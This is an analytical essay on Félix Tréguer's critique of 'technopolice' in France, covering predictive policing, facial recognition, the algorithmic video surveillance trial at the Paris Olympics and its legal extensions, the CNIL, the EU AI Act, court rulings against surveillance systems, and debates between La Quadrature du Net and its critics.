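Since the early 20th century, when the American police chief August Vollmer called for "scientific and modern" policing, reformers have presented technology as a way to make the police fairer. Tréguer's main French example is the body camera. In 2015, civil rights groups wanted officers to give a paper slip to everyone they stopped and searched. Manuel Valls rejected the idea on the government's behalf and promoted body cameras instead, saying they would make police behaviour more transparent.

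Six years later, Tréguer found that the cameras, which had been demanded as a way to watch the police, had protected nobody from abusive stops or police violence. The Interior Ministry chooses which clips to publish, and viewers see events from the officer's position. The cameras can also send live images to command centres, which gives the police another way to watch the public.

A research note from the Gendarmerie's officer academy, which La Quadrature du Net quotes in its slides, argues that facial recognition could end the long controversy over racial profiling in identity checks if the algorithms were free of bias. The checks would be "permanent and general", so everyone would face the treatment that minorities had complained about.

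These examples show how officials defend surveillance they already want, but it is less clear whether the wish for reform is why they want it.

### Adopting without proof

The sociologist Sarah Brayne spent five years studying surveillance in the Los Angeles police. Tréguer quotes her 2021 book, in which she concludes that the force adopted big data under "immense institutional pressure to conform", when other institutions were starting to rely on algorithmic predictions, and not because evidence showed that it worked better. Tréguer adds that the technology brings prestige. Such imitation can operate alongside any of his four causes, and it would help explain why forces with different problems buy similar products.

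France spends heavily on ordinary cameras, with equally little proof that they work. In Marseille, 500 new cameras cost more than 46 million euros. Lecoquierre and Tréguer cite the national audit court, which in 2020 found no overall link between cameras and either street crime or the share of cases solved.

Evidence mattered when the Los Angeles police gave up two systems. Operation LASER, which used Palantir technology, gave "danger scores" to people on probation or parole. Neighbourhood groups in the Stop LAPD coalition campaigned against it and obtained an internal inquiry, which, in Tréguer's summary, found the criteria random and racist. The force suspended the programme in April 2019. A year later it dropped PredPol as too expensive and not effective enough. PredPol's maker, by then renamed Geolitica, later sold part of its business to SoundThinking, another police technology company.

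French officers who tried PredVol for six months in 2016 found that it gave them no new information, and one called it a "ridiculous experiment". By 2025, La Quadrature du Net thought that systems for forecasting where crime will occur had been abandoned in France, or were at least of minor importance. The causes Tréguer identifies therefore better explain why forces begin such projects than whether they continue them.

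Facial recognition, by contrast, has lasted. The essay reports 400,000 searches of the main criminal records file in 2020 and 8 million photographs in the file. La Quadrature du Net's 2025 report gives about 580,000 searches a year, or more than 1,600 a day, and around 10 million photographs. The simplest explanation is that officers find the software useful when they have a face but no name. Tréguer's account gives this too little weight and also says little about the public's wish for safety. *Safe Cities*, a chapter on the French experience, describes these technologies as seductive because they evoke "the utopia of a crime-free society", which is an attractive promise for a mayor to make.

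### What changes in police work

Tréguer argues that the police are giving up on understanding crime. He told Lecoquierre that, according to the great treatises on policing from the 17th and 18th centuries, the authorities should secure public order in many ways, including by keeping the population fed. The Safe City documents propose only to measure problems and respond efficiently, so the aim becomes "managing disorder". The Paris police, for example, use a method called Risk Terrain Modelling, which scores places by features such as bars, bus stops and street lighting. One of its users named inequality, poverty and unemployment among the causes of crime, but said the method looks for risks in the surroundings.

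Tréguer overstates the change when he calls this "a real rupture" in the history of policing. His own group traces crime mapping to the French lawyer André-Michel Guerry, who in 1829 co-published a map comparing crime with education. PAVED also used data on income and education, which its designer thought could help explain burglaries, but the only response the software could recommend was a patrol.

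"Technopolice" also describes how police work turns into data work. According to Le Mauff's summary, the book argues that pressure to meet targets and expand databases makes officers' contact with the public less human. One example is Smart Police, a program that the French company Edicia says it has sold to more than 350 municipal forces. Officers use it to write reports on their phones, add photographs and even record rumours, while commanders follow them on a map. In the town of Maurepas, it cut the time needed to write a parking ticket from two minutes to 30 seconds. But when La Quadrature du Net asked Nice about the program's predictive module, the city implied that it had never used the module. Much of the change in police work comes from ordinary record-keeping software, with or without artificial intelligence.

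Errors fall most heavily on poor people and minorities, partly because of a feedback loop. Software sends patrols to areas where the police have recorded many offences. The patrols find more offences, and the new records make the software send them back. One person told La Quadrature du Net that they had seen this happen in France, though the group accepts that more research is needed. PAVED's data included nationality and immigration, which increases the risk. According to another of the group's sources, the Gendarmerie also used PAVED's maps to persuade prosecutors to authorise vehicle checks. If so, drivers who had done nothing suspicious faced checks because of a forecast about a place.

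Saxby cites seven confirmed cases in the United States in which facial recognition led to false accusations, six of them against Black people. The Roma woman's "69% similarity" match is a single case and cannot establish an error rate, but it shows that the harm depends on what officials can do with a match and whether anyone compares the two faces.

### A stronger police and a weaker state

According to Le Mauff, "Technopolice" concludes that police technology is "tending towards totalitarianism". He finds this hard to reconcile with the rest of the book, in which the state gives power away by relaxing its rules for companies and directing public money to suit them. Tréguer attributes the new policing to state policy, but Le Mauff thinks Tréguer does not explain how police power can grow while the state's sovereignty weakens.

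Le Mauff looks for an explanation in the work of the German jurist Carl Schmitt, whom the book cites. Schmitt distinguished a state that is total in quantity, because it intervenes throughout social life, from one that is total in "quality and energy", which concentrates on keeping order. The second kind can leave the economy to private interests and still strengthen its police. Le Mauff connects this with "authoritarian liberalism", a term the anti-fascist jurist Hermann Heller coined in 1933.

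Tréguer (2021) had already used the term in *« Il faut défendre la société de contrôle »*, defining it as a regime that guarantees free markets while using repression to shield itself from democratic and social demands. His subject there is the pursuit of hackers in the 1980s. Elites had worried since the protests of the 1960s that their societies were becoming ungovernable, and a 1975 report for the Trilateral Commission, an elite club, complained of an excess of democracy. Hackers then began breaking into computer systems that both governments and large companies depended on. States responded with harsh laws, including a 1986 American act that allowed up to 20 years in prison for unauthorised access. In this case repression and support for business did not conflict, because the state protected business by becoming more repressive.

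The article does not discuss police software, but Tréguer makes the connection elsewhere. He told Lecoquierre that the technocratic control of cities was linked to a "liberal-authoritarian" drift in government, and Le Mauff quotes the book's claim that the Safe City shields "neoliberal capitalism" from the crises it generates. Le Mauff's premise is also open to question, since a state that owns part of Thales and Idemia has not simply surrendered power to them. But Valenciennes turned to Huawei and Toulouse to IBM, and France's domestic intelligence service has a contract with Palantir. Authoritarian liberalism can explain why the authorities wanted these tools, but not why they accepted dependence on companies France does not control.

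## How surveillance trials become law, and whether to regulate or refuse

"Technopolice" describes a "small steps" strategy that turns exceptional surveillance measures into ordinary law. It begins with a local trial that no specific law covers. Parliament then passes a temporary exception, the government adds safeguards that calm objections, and the exception becomes permanent. According to Le Mauff, this has gone on for several decades, and the 2024 Paris Olympics are a clear example.

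### The small steps

Tréguer writes in his essay on police technology that local trials introduce new tools discreetly, because the tools become part of the daily work of people who never asked for them. La Quadrature du Net's *S'opposer à la vidéosurveillance automatisée* (March 2022) listed several French examples. Marseille wanted to detect "abnormal" behaviour, Suresnes let the company XXII train its algorithms on residents, and Roubaix had installed BriefCam, Israeli software that can follow a person from camera to camera. Guedj's *Question écrite n° 13417*, a parliamentary question to the interior minister, cited the investigative outlet Disclose, which had found that more than 200 municipal police forces had been using BriefCam since 2015 without telling the public.

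The next step is a temporary exception. Le Mauff reports that governments used to justify such exceptions by citing urgent threats to public order, but now also cite the need to foster innovation. Tréguer quotes the sociologist Myrtille Picaud, who regards large events as a "de-politicised zone for experimentation" and says the tools tried there can later be used to police demonstrations.

Tréguer thinks safeguards mainly serve to calm public opinion, keep a step ahead of the CNIL and reassure judges who worry about human rights. His best evidence is the Interior Ministry's white paper of November 2020, which acknowledged public "resistance" to new police technology and recommended "long-term pedagogy" and gradual progress. Tréguer compares this with the story of the frog that stays in the pot because the water heats slowly, but notes that a zoologist showed in 2002 that the frog jumps out.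 He also doubts that officials can control the pace of an industry that thrives on disruption, so the word "strategy" may suggest more planning than there was.

Ordinary cameras are a precedent for the last step. France legalised them in public places in 1995, and they became commonplace in the 2000s. The national human rights commission, the CNCDH (2024), observes that only a few human rights organisations still contest them. The commission sees algorithmic video surveillance as continuing the same project, which aims for the police to be everywhere.

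### The Olympic trial

The law of 19 May 2023 on the Paris Games authorised algorithmic video surveillance in France for the first time, as an experiment. Authorities could use the software only to protect sporting, recreational or cultural events that faced a particular risk of terrorism or serious harm to people. They could not use facial recognition. The Revue Politique et Parlementaire gives the experiment's end date as 31 March 2025, more than six months after the Games.

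The authorities interpreted the risk broadly. La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) mentions Taylor Swift concerts, the NRJ Music Awards and Paris Saint-Germain football matches among the events covered.

The official evaluation committee criticised the software's effectiveness and usefulness. La Quadrature du Net's *2025 Activity Report* (2026) calls the committee's conclusions "largely negative". The group is not neutral, but supporters of the trial did not present it as a clear success either. A member reporting to the Assemblée nationale's law committee on preparations for the 2030 Winter Olympics in France said that time had run short in 2024, and gave algorithmic video surveillance as the first example.

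The government had already tried to extend the trial to 2027 through a law on transport security. The Constitutional Council struck out the extension on 24 April 2025 because it had no link, even indirect, with the original bill. The objection was procedural, so the government could put the same measure into a more suitable bill, and it chose the one on the 2030 Games. *Amendement N° CL7* (Allemand, Saulignac and colleagues, 2025), tabled for the Socialist group, proposed deleting the article that extended the trial, but the Assembly rejected the amendment. The new law extended the trial to 2027, so it would end before the Games that were supposed to justify it.

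Parliament then passed a broad public order law, known as RIPOST, in July 2026. The Constitutional Council upheld most of it on 14 August, as RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026) reported. Article 50 extends the trial to 2030. Authorities may now use the software not only at events but also around buildings and places open to the public that are particularly exposed to terrorism or serious violence. Each authorisation can last three months, and authorities can renew it for as long as the threat persists. La Quadrature du Net concludes that surveillance of a given place could become almost permanent. The interior minister will decide which kinds of building qualify, and the list was still unknown in early September 2026.

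The sequence fits Tréguer's argument closely, with two qualifications. The Constitutional Council interrupted it, and the trial had no legal basis from April 2025 until the Olympic law passed in 2026. The authorisation also still has an end date. In May 2026 senators tabled a bill, the Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de loi visant à généraliser la vidéoprotection algorithmique* (2026), to extend the technology's use generally, but supporters of a permanent regime have not yet secured one. Parliament also dropped an amendment that would have legalised similar software in supermarkets.

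### The case for supervised trials

Supporters can reply that the small steps were public. Parliament debated and voted on each extension, and the Constitutional Council reviewed them. Towns were already using the software without any rules, so a law that limits its purposes, excludes facial recognition and requires an evaluation is an improvement. Supporters also complain, reasonably, that a few months of use at very different events may be too little to judge a new tool. In the joint committee where the two chambers agreed on the 2030 Games bill, the Assembly's rapporteur, Véronique Riotton, said the text strengthened ethical support for the staff involved, according to proceedings published by the Sénat.

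Opponents doubted that the state was really supervising the trials. One speaker in the Assemblée nationale's *Deuxième séance du mercredi 17 décembre 2025* (2025) objected that private companies created the algorithms and ran the systems, so the public authorities had no real control over them. The same speaker said that some towns were still using such software illegally, which suggests that a supervised trial does not necessarily replace unsupervised ones.

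The strongest objection concerns the evaluation, because a trial is useful if a bad result can end it. The committee criticised the software, but Parliament extended its use twice, the second time for more places and longer periods. The need for more testing could justify the first extension, but not expanding the scope before better results were available.

### The CNIL and the AI Act

Tréguer also argues that the institutions meant to restrain surveillance have come to assist it. According to Le Mauff, "Technopolice" describes the CNIL as having moved from supervising companies to helping them comply with the rules. The book draws on the political scientist Anne Bellon's finding that the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, created a "compliance market" in which the CNIL takes part. It quotes Philippe Latombe, a member of parliament who strongly supports video surveillance, as saying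 approvingly that the CNIL "has opened its chakras".

The CNIL's account of its work supports part of this charge. The first chapter of its annual report for 2024, CNIL (2025), is about *accompagnement*, or guidance, and covers both surveillance and the Olympics. But the CNIL still enforces the law. In September 2023 it found a system of linked microphones and cameras in Orléans illegal, as La Quadrature du Net (2024) acknowledges. In November its inspectors visited Moirans, a town near Grenoble, and a court later relied on their report. It acted late in both places, and Orléans had disconnected the microphones from the cameras almost a year before the finding.

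The government also limited the CNIL's influence by changing the Olympic bill after consulting the regulator. The Revue Politique et Parlementaire noted that the CNIL had given its opinion on a trial ending in December 2024, not March 2025. The CNIL may be weak as well as too accommodating, and these faults need different remedies.

Tréguer argues that industry and governments turned a proposed ban on facial recognition into a set of exceptions in the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024. The act prohibits police from identifying people by their faces in public places in real time, except to find victims of certain crimes, to prevent a terrorist attack or another serious threat to life, or to locate suspects in serious cases. Police normally need prior authorisation from a judge or an independent authority. These are real limits, but a force that wants to use the exceptions must have the cameras and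 software ready beforehand. The ban also does not cover software that analyses behaviour without identifying anyone, which the Olympic law allowed.

Le Mauff connects the exceptions with "sandboxes", where companies can test products under relaxed rules, and describes the sandboxes as exempt from personal data laws. That overstates what the AI Act allows, because data protection authorities still supervise its sandboxes. His broader point is better supported, because the act treats innovation as a reason for flexibility even in policing.

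### Two victories in court

La Quadrature du Net has had more success against local systems than against national laws. In October 2021, Orléans signed a contract with the company Sensivic to test microphones that detected "abnormal" noises. According to the Tribunal administratif d'Orléans (2024), the device cut sound into samples of about 10 milliseconds and compared them with stored examples, such as breaking glass, explosions or screams. When it found a match, it turned a camera towards the source and alerted an operator. The city argued that the device sensed only vibrations and handled no personal data.

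On 12 July 2024 the court disagreed, because the operator could use the camera to identify people near the noise. It held that the system might be useful for the mayor's policing duties but was not necessary, and it annulled the contract. It did not order the city to stop, since the city had disconnected the microphones from the cameras on 27 October 2022 and said that the trial was over. The judgment did make it legally risky for another town to copy the linked system. It left open whether microphones without cameras would be lawful. La Quadrature du Net's *First victory in court against AI-powered audio surveillance* calls this question minor, because any sound alert needs a second source of information to be useful.

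The second case concerned the town of Moirans, which deployed BriefCam software in 2019 without any formal decision. A resident discovered its use through requests for administrative documents. By the time of the CNIL's inspection, the software was analysing recordings from 38 cameras, mainly to investigate fly-tipping and damage to street furniture. It could filter people by sex, height and clothing, and find someone of similar appearance on other cameras. The town said in its defence that it had not activated facial recognition.

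The Tribunal administratif de Grenoble (2025) ruled on 24 January 2025 that this made no difference. Images that allow someone to be recognised are personal data, and permission to install cameras does not include permission to analyse the footage with algorithms. The town had not set an explicit purpose or any safeguards covering the type of data, the area, the duration or how the public would be informed. The court annulled the mayor's decision and ordered the town to stop using BriefCam at once, but refused the daily fine the group had requested.

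La Quadrature du Net's activity report says the court ruled BriefCam illegal, which goes further than the judgment. The court annulled one town's decision and found no need to consider the group's other arguments, including the claim that the software processed biometric data. Other towns were not parties to the case. A report to the Assemblée nationale notes that investigators may lawfully use software to analyse stored footage in a criminal inquiry.

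These cases bear on Tréguer's doubts about human rights as a lasting safeguard. Judges applied privacy rights against the authorities, and their rulings had practical effects. But the Moirans case took more than three years, and the court's objections almost amount to a list of what a future law should contain. A government can meet those objections by defining a purpose, an area and a time limit, as the French government did for the Olympics.

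Similarly, in 2025 the Conseil d'État found the blocking of TikTok in New Caledonia illegal, but La Quadrature du Net complains in *Censure et surveillance partout, justice nulle part* (2026) that the ruling also showed the government how to block a network lawfully next time. In other cases, authorities or companies carry on after a practice is found illegal. Shops still install supermarket software of the kind Veesion sells, for example, though the Conseil d'État and the CNIL have both found it illegal. The victories are consistent with the view Tréguer takes from Lefort, that rights are worth invoking even though they guarantee nothing.

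### "Stop the machine"

If safeguards make surveillance easier to accept and courts show governments how to legalise it, better regulation may not be enough. Tréguer reaches this conclusion in the last chapter of "L'utopie déchue", whose title raises the question of whether to "stop the machine". As Rossi explains, Tréguer suspects that networked computers may be authoritarian by nature, in which case legal and technical fixes cannot make them safe. Activists who argued only about how computers are used would then have overlooked the problem with the computers themselves.

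The book ends with a reference to Jacques Ellul, a French sociologist and Protestant theologian who criticised what he called the "technological society". In his essay, Tréguer also borrows Ellul's phrase "productivity bluff" to describe police systems that are promoted as efficient but bring bugs, incompatible software and new blind spots. "L'utopie déchue" also cites Ivan Illich, who called for a radical change in how people think about and use technology in *Tools for Conviviality* (1973). Illich is an awkward ally for someone who wants to stop computers because, as Rossi notes, ideas like his also inspired the personal computer movement of the 1970s and 1980s.

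In the essay, Tréguer borrows a narrower position from Sarah Hamid, an American activist and researcher. Hamid objects to treating police technology as only a matter of privacy or free expression. She argues that these are "violent, carceral technologies" because they help put people in prison, and that the aim should be to abolish them, not to make them "a little less invasive".

The Los Angeles police gave up two systems and kept the rest of their equipment, so police software can be abolished without abolishing computers. Refusing a technology can also involve legislation. In its file for members of parliament on the Olympic bill, La Quadrature du Net (2023) argued for a ban, which only a law could impose and courts would have to enforce. The practical disagreement is therefore over whether the law should set conditions for a technology or prohibit it. For those who think the harm is serious,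 the record of the Olympic trial favours prohibition.

### Solutionism in reverse, or not radical enough?

Rossi thinks Tréguer's closing question risks a "reverse technological solutionism". The writer Evgeny Morozov used "solutionism" for the belief that technology can fix social problems, so the reverse would be the belief that removing technology can fix them. Rossi also offers a milder reading, in which "stop the machine" is a provocation that invites readers to judge technology itself as well as its uses.

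The objection is stronger than Rossi allows, because Tréguer's own history supports it. States censored and spied on people for centuries before the computer, so they would presumably continue without it. The best reply is Huxley's remark about liberty and inefficient government. Without automated analysis, the police could still watch anyone, but not everyone at once. This justifies refusing particular tools, but it does not show that the world would be freer without computers, which have also helped people organise and expose abuses.

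The opposite criticism comes from Pièces et main d'œuvre, a French group hostile to industrial technology. In June 2022, La Quadrature du Net was touring northern France with a "Technopolice caravan" to recruit people for its collective complaint. Pièces et main d'œuvre (2022) responded with *L'escroquerie du citoyennisme numérique* ("the fraud of digital citizenship"). In it, Tomjo and Marius Blouin argue that "police" originally meant the organisation of a whole society, and that "technopolice" should mean its organisation by technology. On this definition, technopolice includes smart meters, automated warehouses and self-driving trains as well as cameras. They claim that by attacking only police uses, La Quadrature du Net sorts good computing from bad and so protects computerisation itself. They compare it to a trade union that suggests improvements to the company.

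They also mock the group's reliance on legal expertise and on money from George Soros's foundation, which has since stopped funding it. They prefer the movements against smart meters and 5G, which attacked the infrastructure instead of waiting for better laws.

Tréguer had already used "police" in this broader sense and questioned computerisation itself in 2019, three years before this criticism. The criticism fits the group better, because its campaign did concentrate on policing and it has always defended free software and a decentralised internet.

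The group has since moved some way towards its critics. In 2024 it helped found a collective on the environmental damage done by data centres, and in 2025 it launched Hiatus, a coalition "against AI and its world". But it put aside a planned campaign for the right to live offline because it lacked staff time, and in 2025 it was preparing a campaign to make alternatives to the large social networks work together. It still wants a different internet and has not adopted Pièces et main d'œuvre's position that there should be none.

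A narrower focus also has advantages that Tomjo and Blouin ignore. A court can annul a contract for microphones but not computerisation as a whole. The group also needs the support of the many people who dislike street cameras but would not give up their phones.

### The books and the group's own texts

The group's brochure on algorithmic video surveillance shares several arguments with Tréguer's work. La Quadrature du Net (2025) objects to words such as "smart", "optimize" and "rationalize", which it thinks disguise an ideology of total surveillance. Tréguer likewise treats rationalisation as a promise that police managers make to themselves. The brochure and "Technopolice" also both discuss how the software transforms police practices. Both came out in French in 2024 and draw on years of shared investigation, so the similarities more likely come from that work than from one text influencing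 the other.

In two statements from autumn 2026, La Quadrature du Net applied the small steps argument to protest. The October statement concerns a movement that began with high school pupils and grew into protests over the cost of living. In it, the group reported that police were relying heavily on images from street cameras, shops, drones and the protesters' own videos. It also cited Disclose's figure of up to a million facial recognition searches in the criminal records file in 2024, well above the group's earlier figure.

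The November statement, La Quadrature du Net's *Le gouvernement utilise la répression antiterroriste contre la contestation sociale* (2026), traces another exceptional power over eleven years. After the 2015 attacks, the state of emergency let the government place people under house arrest without a judge. A 2017 law made a version of this power permanent for terrorism cases, and the authorities used it almost exclusively against Muslims. In autumn 2026 the Interior Ministry used it to keep environmental, anti-fascist and pro-Palestinian activists away from demonstrations. Although house arrest needs no artificial intelligence, this power has gone through every step that "Technopolice" describes, including becoming permanent, which algorithmic video surveillance has not yet done.

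The resemblance does not prove that the group took the argument from the book, since Tréguer may have learned as much from its campaign against the state of emergency as he contributed to it. The October statement also differs from the end of "L'utopie déchue". It defends social networks against politicians who want to block them, because young protesters use them to speak for themselves and to organise.
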